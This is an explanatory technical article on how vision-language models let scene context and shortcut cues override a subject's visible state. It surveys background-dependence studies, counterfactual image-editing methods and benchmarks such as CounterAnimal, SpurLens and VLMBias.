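# Scene context overriding the state of the subject in the judgments of vision-language models

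## What it means to judge a subject by its surroundings

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text together and answers in text. Suppose someone gives one a photograph of a dog on a sofa and asks, "How is this dog feeling?" The model answers "relaxed". The dog's body may support that answer, with loose muscles and a head resting on its paws. The sofa may support it just as well, because people mostly photograph dogs on sofas when nothing is wrong. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model relied on the dog's body or the setting.

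The *subject* is the person, animal, object or body part that the question is about, here the dog. Its *state* is its condition at that moment, such as in pain, calm, injured, diseased or in danger. *Scene context* is everything else in the image, including the room, the background, nearby objects and other people. A plastic veterinary collar is not part of the dog, so it counts as scene context even though it is good evidence of a recent operation.

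A *context override* is an answer that follows the scene context even though the subject's visible state points to a different answer. An example is a model answering "relaxed" for a dog on a sofa that has a hunched back and a swollen, half-closed eye. If the dog is asleep with its back to the camera and shows no sign either way, the same answer is a reasonable inference from the room. When Martvel, Zamansky and colleagues (2025) pasted dogs onto new backgrounds in *Investigating the capabilities of large vision language models in dog emotion recognition*, one OpenAI model's answers shifted in the direction the background suggested.

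### From patches and words to an answer

Many current open models share one layout. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes its three parts in a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder, which is a neural network for images, turns small squares of the picture into lists of numbers. A small network called the merger compresses each two-by-two block of these lists into one visual token, the unit in which the rest of the system handles the picture. A large language model then takes the visual tokens and the words of the question and produces the answer piece by piece. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), in the previous Qwen generation the lists for the squares enter the language model's context in the same way as the list for any word.

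*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for Gemma 3, a model from Google. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 visual tokens, each corresponding to a square of 56 by 56 pixels. A dog that fills a tenth of the image accounts for about 26 tokens, and the room accounts for the other 230. A half-closed eye may take up only a fraction of a token. The encoder mixes information between patches, so a token can carry information from other parts of the image, but nothing in this layout distinguishes the subject from its surroundings. How much each token affects the answer depends on what the model learned in training.

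At the last step, the language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers who run an open model can record these probabilities, which give them a graded score in addition to the word it outputs.

Much of the training material consists of captioned pictures from the web, and captions leave out a great deal. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that "at the game today!" is a likelier caption than a sentence about 37 people standing behind a field. They estimated that only 0.1 per cent of the captions in LAION-2B, a very large web collection, describe a visible spatial relation, and that another 0.1 per cent contain a negation that is true of the picture. They did not count remarks about a subject's condition, but people plausibly leave those out too. Hardly anyone captions a healthy dog "not in pain". An owner who posts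 a picture from the waiting room writes "poor Bella at the vet" and doesn't mention that Bella's ears are flat and that she keeps her weight off one leg. The word "poor" is then paired with a picture in which the waiting room is the largest and most consistent feature.

Developers have tried to enrich such captions. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, an earlier Qwen model rewrote web captions into fuller descriptions of objects, layout and context. But if the rewriting model inferred people's moods from the rooms they were in, the new captions would present those inferences as observations. More data alone does not seem to solve the problem either. Kamath and colleagues tested spatial reasoning, reasoning about time, counting and negation, and found that larger datasets, larger models and more languages did not produce these skills by default. Annotations collected specifically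 for these skills did help.

### Shortcut learning

The tie between waiting rooms and sick dogs is one case of a pattern that *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes across many kinds of AI system. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. *Shortcut* can also mean the cue that such a rule relies on, which predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. The cue fails in cases where it no longer occurs with the right answer.

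Their smallest example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorts new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes are moved to other positions, its performance falls to random guessing because it has learned the positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Finding out which rule the network learned requires pictures on which the rules give different answers, and a test set from the same source as the training set doesn't contain any.

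A medical case from the same paper is closer to the dog example. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. Here the subject is the lungs, the state is pneumonia, and the cue lies outside the lungs.

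Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons why shortcuts persist that apply directly to scenes. First, the usual training objective for classifiers puts little pressure on a network to keep learning once it has found one simple predictor. Second, many correlations in the data also exist in the world. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a larger sample of photographs reproduces that correlation.

The pneumonia case also shows a problem with the definition. A hospital's pneumonia rate is information about a patient there, and a doctor would be right to consider it, so relying on something outside the subject cannot be an error in itself.

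### When the surroundings are good evidence

Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Reliability*, argue against labelling features as reliable or spurious regardless of context. Their main example is a self-driving car, which should not follow a neighbouring car through a red light. At a pedestrian crossing, however, a neighbouring car that brakes is evidence of a pedestrian whom the first car's sensors cannot detect, so always ignoring neighbouring cars would be dangerous. They make the same argument about image backgrounds, which should count when the foreground object is hidden or ambiguous.

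Probability theory gives a rule for how much they should count. For two possible states, ill and well:

posterior odds of ill = prior odds × evidence from the scene × evidence from the subject

The prior odds express the *prior*, a model's estimate of how likely the dog is to be ill before the model uses any evidence from the image. Each evidence term is the probability of this scene (or this visible sign) if the dog is ill, divided by its probability if the dog is well.

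If the prior odds that the subject is ill are even, they are 1 to 1. A cosy room favours "well" by 9 to 1, so the scene term is 1/9. A visible sign, the swollen eye, favours "ill" by 50 to 1. The posterior odds are 1 × 1/9 × 50, or about 5.6 to 1 for "ill", a probability of roughly 85 per cent. Without the room, the odds would be 50 to 1, so the room properly lowers them, but the swollen eye still determines the answer.

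On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes an addition, and it is then easy to describe a model that gives one source too little weight:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + w₁ × log scene evidence + w₂ × log subject evidence

With both weights at 1, this is the correct rule. A model that halves the weight on the sign replaces the factor of 50 with its square root, about 7.1. The odds become 7.1/9, or about 0.8 to 1, and the model answers "well". This is a context override, even though the sign shifted the odds in the right direction. With these numbers, any weight on the sign below about 0.56 produces the same mistake if the weight on the room is correct. So does any weight on the room above about 1.8 if the weight on the sign is correct.

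Some evidence suggests that models combine evidence in roughly this way. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open models a text passage and an image that supported different answers, scrambled the text and blurred the image to varying degrees, and fitted a weight for each source. They then predicted the models' preferences on new examples with new combinations of scrambling and blurring. The formula accounted for 80 to 86 per cent of the variation in three models and 69 per cent in the fourth. With both weights fixed at 1, it accounted for only 48 to 72 per cent, so the models did over- or underweight their sources. The formula is also a useful way to think about conflicts between scene and subject, but this experiment only tested conflicts between text and image, and no comparable test exists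 for scene and subject.

Multiplying the terms in the example is valid only if scene and sign are independent among dogs in the same state. Panting does depend on the scene, because a healthy but nervous dog may pant in a clinic. Panting there is therefore weaker evidence of illness than panting on a sofa at home.

The 9 to 1 ratio also depends on where the pictures come from. It might hold for photographs that owners post for their friends. Among photographs that owners send to a veterinary advice line, sick dogs lie on sofas too, and the ratio falls towards 1 to 1. A model that still applies the 9 to 1 ratio to the advice line photographs is using a shortcut, although its arithmetic has not changed.

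Finally, the sign has to be strong. If the eye had favoured "ill" by only 5 to 1, the correct odds of "ill" would have been 5 to 9, and "well" would have been the better answer. An experiment on context override therefore needs subjects whose visible state is enough to establish the right answer.

### Scene swaps and state swaps

To test whether a model's answer depends on the subject or its surroundings, researchers make a *counterfactual edit*, changing one part of the image and keeping the rest fixed, and check whether the answer changes. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) sets out the statistical background. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both taking a drug and not taking it, so researchers usually rely on averages over groups. A model that answers without random variation is easier to study, because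 an experimenter can give it both versions of the same picture.

A *scene swap* keeps the subject and replaces the surroundings. The correct answer stays the same, so a clear change in the model's answer is probably due to the scene. A *state swap* keeps the surroundings and changes the subject's condition. The images before and after a state swap form a *contrastive pair*, two similar images with different correct answers, so a model that gives the same answer to both is wrong on at least one. Crossing the two swaps produces four images. The scores below are invented and give the log-odds of "ill" against "well", so a positive score means the model answers "ill".

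| Visible state of the dog | Living room | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Well | −3: answers "well", correct | +1: answers "ill", wrong |
| Ill | −1: answers "well", wrong | +4: answers "ill", correct |

Write S(state, scene) for the score in a cell. The average effect of each factor is the mean of the two differences that it makes:

scene effect = ½ × {[S(well, clinic) − S(well, room)] + [S(ill, clinic) − S(ill, room)]} = ½ × (4 + 5) = 4.5

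state effect = ½ × {[S(ill, room) − S(well, room)] + [S(ill, clinic) − S(well, clinic)]} = ½ × (2 + 3) = 2.5

In this invented example, changing the room moves the score almost twice as far as changing the dog's state. The interaction is the state effect in the clinic minus the state effect in the living room, or 3 − 2 = 1, so the same sign of illness shifts the score slightly more in the clinic. A real experiment averages these effects over many dogs. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) similarly splits a hazard score for workers and excavators into parts.

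Ordinary photographs come mostly from two of the four cells, healthy dogs at home and sick dogs in clinics. The invented model makes no mistakes on those two. Its *sensitivity* (the share of true cases it flags) and *specificity* (the share of harmless cases it clears) are both 100 per cent. Both figures drop to 50 per cent over all four cells. A benchmark built from typical photographs would not reveal the problem.

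The scores can also show an effect when the answer doesn't change. In the living room, the state swap moves the score from −3 to −1, but the answer remains "well". The sign of illness affects the model's judgment, but the room outweighs it. Someone who recorded only the answers might conclude that the model cannot detect the illness and try to improve its vision, when the model needs to give the sign more weight relative to the room.

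A third kind of image helps to separate them further. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compares answers to full photographs with answers to versions in which grey replaces everything except one object. Adding a grey column to the table above would show whether the model can read the dog's state with the room hidden. If the model misses the swollen eye even against grey, its mistake in the living room doesn't prove that the scene overrode the dog's state.

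The room is evidence of the subject's state, so a scene effect above zero is not in itself a fault. A model is at fault when it answers wrongly in the two cells where scene and state disagree and the state is clearly visible.

### Threats to edited images

All of this assumes that an edit changes only what the experimenter meant to change, and image editing rarely works so cleanly.

A pasted subject may have hard edges, and an erased one may leave a smear, so a model could respond to these editing marks. The simplest control is to put the same marks into every image being compared. Zhou removed all the workers from each construction photograph, then made two pictures by pasting the same cut-out figure back in at different places, so both had gone through the same processing. The picture with no workers, which had been edited in nearly the same way, served as a further comparison.

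Another control is to have the image editor reproduce a picture without changing it. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), researchers had an editor remove one object from each of 500 pictures, and separately told the same editor to reproduce each picture unaltered. One model changed 9.4 per cent of its answers after the removals and 3.6 per cent after the reproductions. When the model wrote out its reasoning before it answered, the figures were 13.8 and 8.0 per cent. The removals clearly had an effect of their own, but a scene-swap experiment without this control shows very little if only a few per cent of answers change.

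Wrong scale and wrong lighting are harder to balance out because they depend on the match between subject and scene. A dog as tall as the examination table, or one lit from the left in a room lit from the right, looks wrong in only one picture. Martvel and colleagues found that their model left more dogs unclassified on most of the new backgrounds, and they suspected that visibly artificial images and dogs of the wrong size were the cause. Zhou kept both positions of the worker on roughly the same strip of ground to keep the apparent distance from the camera steady. A second round also kept the figure's height at 9.5 to 14 per cent of the image and added a soft shadow under the feet. To control for lighting, an experimenter can choose backgrounds with similar light, or paste the subject back into its original room and check that the model's answer stays the same.

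An image of an implausible scene, such as a dog alone on an operating table, may be technically perfect and still have no clear correct answer. To guard against this, people check the images before any model is tested on them. Zhou checked every pair by hand against seven criteria, including a plausible position and an unaltered scene, and rejected 420 of the first 500, mostly because the worker was too small to identify. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, three annotators checked a sample of pairs that had already passed automatic filters. They found the intended object correctly removed in 93 per cent of their judgments and the question still answerable in 86 per cent.

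The most serious threat is an edit that changes more than intended, such as a scene swap that also alters the subject. Generative editors learn from the same kind of pictures as the models under test, and they learn the same associations. Shukla gives the example of an edit to a person's apparent gender that also adds makeup. Similarly, an instruction to make a dog look ill could dim the room or thin the dog's coat. In a scene swap, the remedy is to copy the subject's pixels unchanged. In a state swap, software can compare the two versions and reject the pair if the change extends too far beyond its target. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* discards a pair when more than 20 per cent of the pixels differ, or when less than half of the changed area lies on the object the edit was meant to remove. Only 36 and 41 per cent of the candidates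 in its two collections passed.

Rejecting that many pictures skews the set toward those that were easy to edit, perhaps ones with large subjects and plain backgrounds. Zhou also repeated part of the analysis on unedited site photographs that people had labelled, for two other reasons. Edited images may carry traces of the pasting, and distance measured in the picture only approximates the operating radius that people judge on site. Unedited photographs avoid both problems, but they can hardly replace a result from edited pairs, only confirm it, because they differ from one another in many ways at once.

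## Animals and objects recognised by their backgrounds

Researchers studied how backgrounds affect object recognition before anyone tested how models judge a subject's condition. Recognising an animal is easier than judging its condition, for two reasons. First, the background doesn't change what an animal is, but it can be real evidence of the animal's condition, since a dog in a clinic is more likely to be ill. Second, a cow's whole outline shows that it is a cow, while pain may show only in a half-closed eye. A model that fails to recognise a cow on a beach may also miss signs of pain, but its error rate on one task is a poor guide to its error rate on the other.

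### Cows by the sea and coyotes at new sites

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with photographs of cows labelled by a commercial recognition service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its five highest-scoring labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal.

A few photographs are weak evidence, so the main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Each camera's background barely changes between pictures, and no photographer chooses the framing. The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal such as coyotes and birds. They trained a network on pictures taken at ten of the sites on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures from the same sites on odd-numbered days and on pictures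 from nine new sites. Excluding empty frames, it misclassified 19.06 per cent of images from the training sites and 41.04 per cent of images from the new ones.

Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14 per cent at familiar sites and 19.56 per cent at new ones, so the rate at new sites was still more than double. The remaining gap may come partly from the ground visible inside the box, and partly from differences in camera, lighting and angle. Each site also had its own mix of species, although the overall mix was similar at familiar and new sites. A network that recognises a site can predict the usual animal there, much as the pneumonia classifier used a hospital's disease rate. The experiment shows that recognition depended on the site, but it can't separate these causes. *WildIng* (2026) combines the pictures with images from the Serengeti to evaluate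 a wildlife model across regions.

### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large labelled collection that researchers have long used to train and test image classifiers. The team grouped some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes, including dogs, birds, insects and vehicles.

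The main comparison uses two sets of images with objects pasted onto new backgrounds. In one set, each object stands on a background from another picture of its class, such as an insect on another insect's leaf. In the other set, the background comes from a random class. Both sets have the same marks from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of a matching background. That difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer categories nor more training pictures explained much of the gap between the two groups of networks.

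"Noise or Signal: The Role of Image Backgrounds in Object Recognition" tested each object against many backgrounds to find the most misleading one. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the classifier answer with the background's class. A randomly chosen background would fool the classifier less often. The most misleading insect background made it classify 52 per cent of the non-insect objects as insects.

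Xiao and colleagues trained other networks on pictures with the object blacked out or covered with a strip of background. These networks still classified around 40 to 50 per cent of test images correctly, against 11 per cent for guessing. Part of this accuracy came from the size of the covered area, because a network trained only on cut-out objects scored about 23 per cent on such pictures. The rest presumably came from the background itself. The standard classifier also relied on backgrounds, and on about 35 per cent of ordinary test images it was right only when the original background was present. The original background rarely caused it to misclassify an image.

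Training on randomly swapped backgrounds nearly removed the dependence on backgrounds. It raised accuracy on mismatched images by 17 points or more, but lowered accuracy on the original photographs, where the background had helped. More accurate classifiers were better at classifying images from the background alone and lost less accuracy when the background was wrong.

### Farmed animals indoors

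A background can be common in the world but rare in training pictures. In *Speciesist bias in AI*, Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022) noted that popular image collections mostly show cows, pigs and chickens outdoors, although most farmed animals live in crowded indoor housing. They collected 100 pictures each of free-range hens, factory-farmed hens, free-range pigs and factory-farmed pigs, and tested five classifiers trained on ImageNet. All five did worse on the factory-farmed animals, four of them by 21 to 46 per cent. The fifth, a Vision Transformer, was affected least. Many current image encoders use this type of network.

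The comparison uses different animals in different photographs, rather than the same animal placed in different scenes. The researchers chose pictures in which the animal was clearly visible and was the main subject, but bars, crowding and poor light may still have contributed to the result. Even so, a system tested on typical photographs of pigs would do worst in the places where most pigs live.

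Hagendorff and colleagues expected image generators to learn the same bias. *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI* (Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk, 2025) found the bias in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, but traced it to a different source, the language model that expands the user's request before the image is drawn. The researchers asked for "A dairy farm" 100 times, and every picture showed cows on pasture because the language model had added green fields to the request. When they instructed it to leave the request unchanged, 60 per cent of the pictures showed cows indoors. Pictures of pig farms had shown pigs roaming outdoors, but with the same instruction 96 per cent showed indoor pens. A language model that rewrites training captions could also add such details.

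### CLIP and the case for language

The early classifiers learned from a fixed list of labels, whereas CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captions. It has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for a picture and its caption similar. To classify a picture, a user compares it with phrases such as "A photo of a vulture" and takes the closest match. CLIP therefore needs no further training for a new set of categories. Many vision-language models use an encoder of this kind to process images.

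CLIP did far better than earlier classifiers on the standard tests of unusual images, which suggested that learning from language might remove the dependence on backgrounds. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) objected that researchers had designed those tests around the mistakes of ImageNet classifiers. CLIP learned from different data and could have picked up other shortcuts.

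The CounterAnimal test uses photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share sightings of wildlife. Its creators removed unclear pictures, labelled the backgrounds of the rest by hand, and measured one CLIP model's accuracy for every combination of animal and background. They kept the 45 animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5 per cent between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard group. The easy group has 7,174 photographs and the hard group has 5,926. The model recognised 97.62 per cent of polar bears on snow and 70.91 per cent of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.76 per cent against the sky to 41.84 per cent in trees.

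Those figures overstate the problem, because the same model was used to select the photographs. The other CLIP models that Wang and colleagues tested are better evidence, and they all did worse on the hard group, by 9 to 24 points. ImageNet classifiers lost less, but this doesn't show that they are more robust in general, because a test made from the mistakes of one family of models tends to be hardest for that family. This was also the objection to the older tests.

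The photographs in CounterAnimal differ in more than their backgrounds. For example, a vulture has its wings spread in the sky but usually folds them in a tree. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that a model's accuracy can fall on such a test even if the model doesn't rely on the background, and that high accuracy doesn't prove that it relies on the animal. The paper introduces a dataset of controlled image variants and a method for estimating which regions of an image CLIP used. *SwordBench* (2026) still uses CounterAnimal, with the common backgrounds as training data and the uncommon ones as the test.

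### Whether larger models solve it

The table below uses CounterAnimal to compare CLIP models that differ in size and training data. The first three columns of figures come from Wang and colleagues. The last column divides the error rate on uncommon backgrounds by the error rate on common ones.

| CLIP model and training data | Common background | Uncommon background | Drop in points | Ratio of error rates |
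|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base size, 400 million web pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 1.8 |
| Base size, 2 billion web pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| Base size, 2 billion filtered pairs | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | 2.0 |
| Large, 2 billion web pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| Large, 1 billion filtered pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| Largest, 2 billion web pairs | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

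Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better-filtered data help, while more data alone does little. The drop column is consistent with this, since training the base model on five times as much web data (2 billion pairs) reduced its drop by only one point, but the largest model trained on those pairs had about half the base model's drop. *From What to How* (2025) likewise found that larger CLIP models were better at telling real members of a class from pictures that contain only a misleading cue.

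Larger models make fewer mistakes on every background, but the ratio column shows that an uncommon background still nearly doubles their error rate. Size seems to have improved recognition in general without making the models proportionally less sensitive to the background. The shrinking drop in accuracy matters more to someone who wants few errors. The ratio is a better guide to whether the background still affects the answer, and on this evidence it does.

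Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the degree of mismatch between objects and backgrounds. They erased the original object from 1,137 ImageNet backgrounds, pasted in new objects, and ranked each new object by how visually different its class was from the original one. A background that had held a bird might receive a similar bird, a less similar animal or a television. Across 35 models, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the most different objects than for the most similar ones, and CLIP followed the same trend. Every image contained a pasted object, so pasting marks alone can't explain the decline. The decline also held after the researchers allowed for the object's size, position and visible edges.

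Accuracy fell on average as the object became less similar, but it rose on a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with human surroundings than natural ones. The researchers derived their measure of difference from the way image classifiers arrange their categories, and distances based on the meanings of words gave differently shaped curves.

Bersch and colleagues also examined where recognition failed inside one Vision Transformer. They read off a class prediction for each image patch at the last layer. In some wrong answers, many patch predictions were correct, but the network's final summary of the image did not reflect them. Re-ranking the answers by the evidence in the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they had used to develop the method. In most of the additional errors at large distances, however, few patch predictions were correct, so a better final step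 could repair only some of the failures.

### Discounting the background in CLIP

If the background adds its own support for a wrong answer, one remedy is to estimate that support and subtract it. You, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, had already adjusted CLIP's representations to make it more reliable across groups of images without labels for the groups. The method of Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, needs no further training at all. It first splits CLIP's representation of an image into contributions from its patches. A patch that resembles none of the candidate classes counts mostly as background. For each class c, such as "waterbird", the method then computes

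corrected score(c) = score(whole image, c) − λ × score

where λ sets how much of the background's support to remove. If water alone already scores highly for "waterbird", that class loses most. The method also combines the object's part of the representation with other scenes, corrects those scores in the same way and averages them. This is a scene swap carried out on lists of numbers, without editing a picture.

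Peng and colleagues tested a method that uses substitute scenes on Waterbirds, a set of images in which other researchers had pasted land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. The most informative figure is accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background, which rose for CLIP's ViT-B/32 version from 34.6 per cent to between 65.7 and 79.2 per cent, depending on where the substitute scenes came from. Average accuracy also rose. The gains were smaller on pictures of cars with mismatched backgrounds, where accuracy went from 37.2 per cent to at most 48.0 per cent.

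In their uncorrected scores, CLIP's accuracy in the worst group rose from 34.6 to 50.9 to 52.5 per cent across the three smaller versions, then fell to 41.3 per cent in the largest.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, take a more direct approach and hide the background. A segmentation model outlines every object, and the classifier then sees one object at a time, for instance on plain grey. Accuracy improved on all the background tests they used and came close to 100 per cent on some. The hard part is choosing the right object. One of their two selection methods used the correct label, which no deployed system would have, and they present it as a measure of what good outlines could achieve.

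Discounting the background is fairly safe when the task is to name a bird, but a system judging how a dog is doing would lose useful evidence, such as a veterinary collar, if it hid or subtracted everything except the dog.

### Cues that make objects appear and disappear

CLIP only matches pictures to phrases, but *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested vision-language models that answer questions in text. It also automated the search for misleading cues. For each target object, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 lists things that often appear with it, such as a road. An object detector then scores a large set of photographs for each cue. The researchers take the 50 or 100 highest-scoring photographs and the same number of the lowest-scoring, and ask the model being tested whether it sees the target, using three wordings of the question.

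They do this once with photographs that all contain the target and once with photographs that don't. The first comparison shows how much recognition suffers when the cue is missing. The second shows how often the cue leads the model to report an object that isn't there, an error known as hallucination. For each object they report the cue with the largest effect. These are the results for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

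| Model | Target present, cue present: "yes" | Target present, cue absent: "yes" | Target absent, cue present: "yes" | Target absent, cue absent: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

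Recognition fell by 10 to 20 points without the cue. When the cue was present, hallucinations became about 5 to 23 times as common on COCO and 10 to 26 times as common on a set of ImageNet pictures. The paper's headline figure of a more than tenfold increase is therefore typical for ImageNet but too high for most models on COCO. The largest increases start from very low rates. GPT-4o-mini's 26-fold increase, for example, was from 0.2 to 5.2 per cent.

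The averages use the strongest cue for each object, so they are larger than they would be for a typical cue. Hosseini and colleagues compared the gaps with a random baseline and concluded that chance did not explain them. People who checked the detector's output agreed with it in 93 per cent of cases on COCO and 90 per cent on ImageNet. However, the photographs are unedited, so a hydrant away from the street may also be smaller or partly hidden.

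Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, is the newest model in the comparison. Its recognition gap was smaller than Qwen2-VL's on COCO (10.5 against 15.2 points) but larger on the ImageNet pictures (13.8 against 6.7). Hosseini and colleagues warn against comparing models by these gaps, because their method is meant to find strong cues reliably, not necessarily the strongest one for each model and dataset. The gaps do show that the newer model still has the problem.

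Part of the recognition gap already exists before the language model receives the image. The researchers trained simple classifiers directly on the output of a vision encoder and found an average gap of about 6 points, similar to that of the complete Qwen2-VL model on the same dataset. Changing the wording of the question helped little. When they told Qwen2-VL which cue was most likely to mislead it, its hallucination rate with the cue present fell from 9.5 to 4.8 per cent, but its recognition of real objects without their usual cue also fell, from 91.9 to 88.9 per cent. Asking the model to describe the image before answering produced a larger shift of the same kind. Both changes seem to have made the model more likely to answer "no", which reduces false alarms without improving its ability to detect the object.

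### From objects to what is happening

Questions about actions and conditions are closer to judgments of state than object recognition is. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for misleading cues in everyday questions about images. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a strong model, 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then used GPT-4o to flag errors that appeared to be due to a spurious correlation, the kind of link between a cue and an answer that a shortcut relies on. It flagged 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.

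The last step tested each explanation with synthetic pictures. If the model had answered "rainy" because someone was holding an umbrella in sunshine, for example, GPT-4o would write two descriptions of a sunny scene, one with an umbrella and one without, and an image generator would make ten pictures from each. The researchers kept a case only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. That left 124 types of spurious correlation, each with its original photograph and ten synthetic pictures containing the cue, making 1,364 questions. In one type, the scene overrides the subject's state, and a model wrongly judges a person near a lake to be wet.

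On the original photographs, the best of 15 models scored 37.9 per cent and the best closed model 37.1, while random guessing would give 40.7. Scores fell below chance because the collection consists of questions in which a cue had led GPT-4o to a particular wrong answer, and other models were apparently drawn to the same answer. This selection also largely explains GPT-4o's own score of 15.3 per cent. The synthetic pictures are a somewhat fairer test, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on them, at 51.5 per cent. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64 and 85 per cent. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results cannot be taken as scores for the models of late 2026.

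Larger models were not consistently more accurate than smaller ones in the same family. Llama-3.2 with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) beat the 90-billion version on both the original and the synthetic photographs. A warning in the prompt helped more here than in the SpurLens experiments. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name possible misleading features before it answered, its accuracy on the original photographs rose from 16.1 to 41.9 per cent, still about chance level.

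Further training had a much larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on synthetic pictures of some types of spurious correlation and tested it on types it had not seen. Accuracy on the original misleading photographs rose from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2 to 67.2 per cent. Training on ordinary questions alone produced no gain on the photographs, so the improvement did not come from practice with the format. Training on a mixture of both kinds of data gave 64.8 per cent on the misleading photographs and 74.5 per cent on ordinary questions.

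Yang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to attend more to the whole scene. Its worse performance on ordinary questions also fits another explanation. The tempting answer was wrong in every synthetic training picture, so a model could do well by learning to avoid tempting answers. It would then fail on ordinary questions, where the tempting answer is usually right. Contrastive pairs could distinguish the two explanations. A model that uses the whole scene should answer "sunny" for an umbrella under a clear sky and "rainy" for the same umbrella in a downpour.

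## Familiar animals and logos with altered parts

Adding a fifth leg to a picture of a puma is a state swap that changes the correct answer to "How many legs does this animal have?" The number of legs is easier to judge than pain or illness because anyone can count them.

A model that answers "four" for the five-legged puma could be relying on the landscape, which suggests an ordinary wild animal, or on the head and coat, which suggest a puma and therefore four legs. The answer would be a context override only if the model relied on the landscape.

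### Extra legs, stripes and stars

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLMBias, a test built from edits of this kind. OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known animal species, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated a side view of each one and added a leg. People checked the results and kept 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Image generators also altered the logos of three car brands and two shoe brands, for example by adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe. The researchers used code to make the test's flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. Each picture comes in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

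Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all recognised every subject and gave every count correctly on a set of unaltered pictures. On the test images, their mean accuracy was 17.05 per cent, and 75.70 per cent of their answers matched the familiar count.

| Task | Alteration | Correct answers | Familiar answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | One leg added | 2.12% | 94.14% |
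| Car and shoe logos | Points, circles, stripes or curves changed | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | Half redrawn so that the usual answer is wrong | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |

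The illusions raise the average because they are yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score 50 per cent. The mean for the other six tasks is 11.4 per cent.

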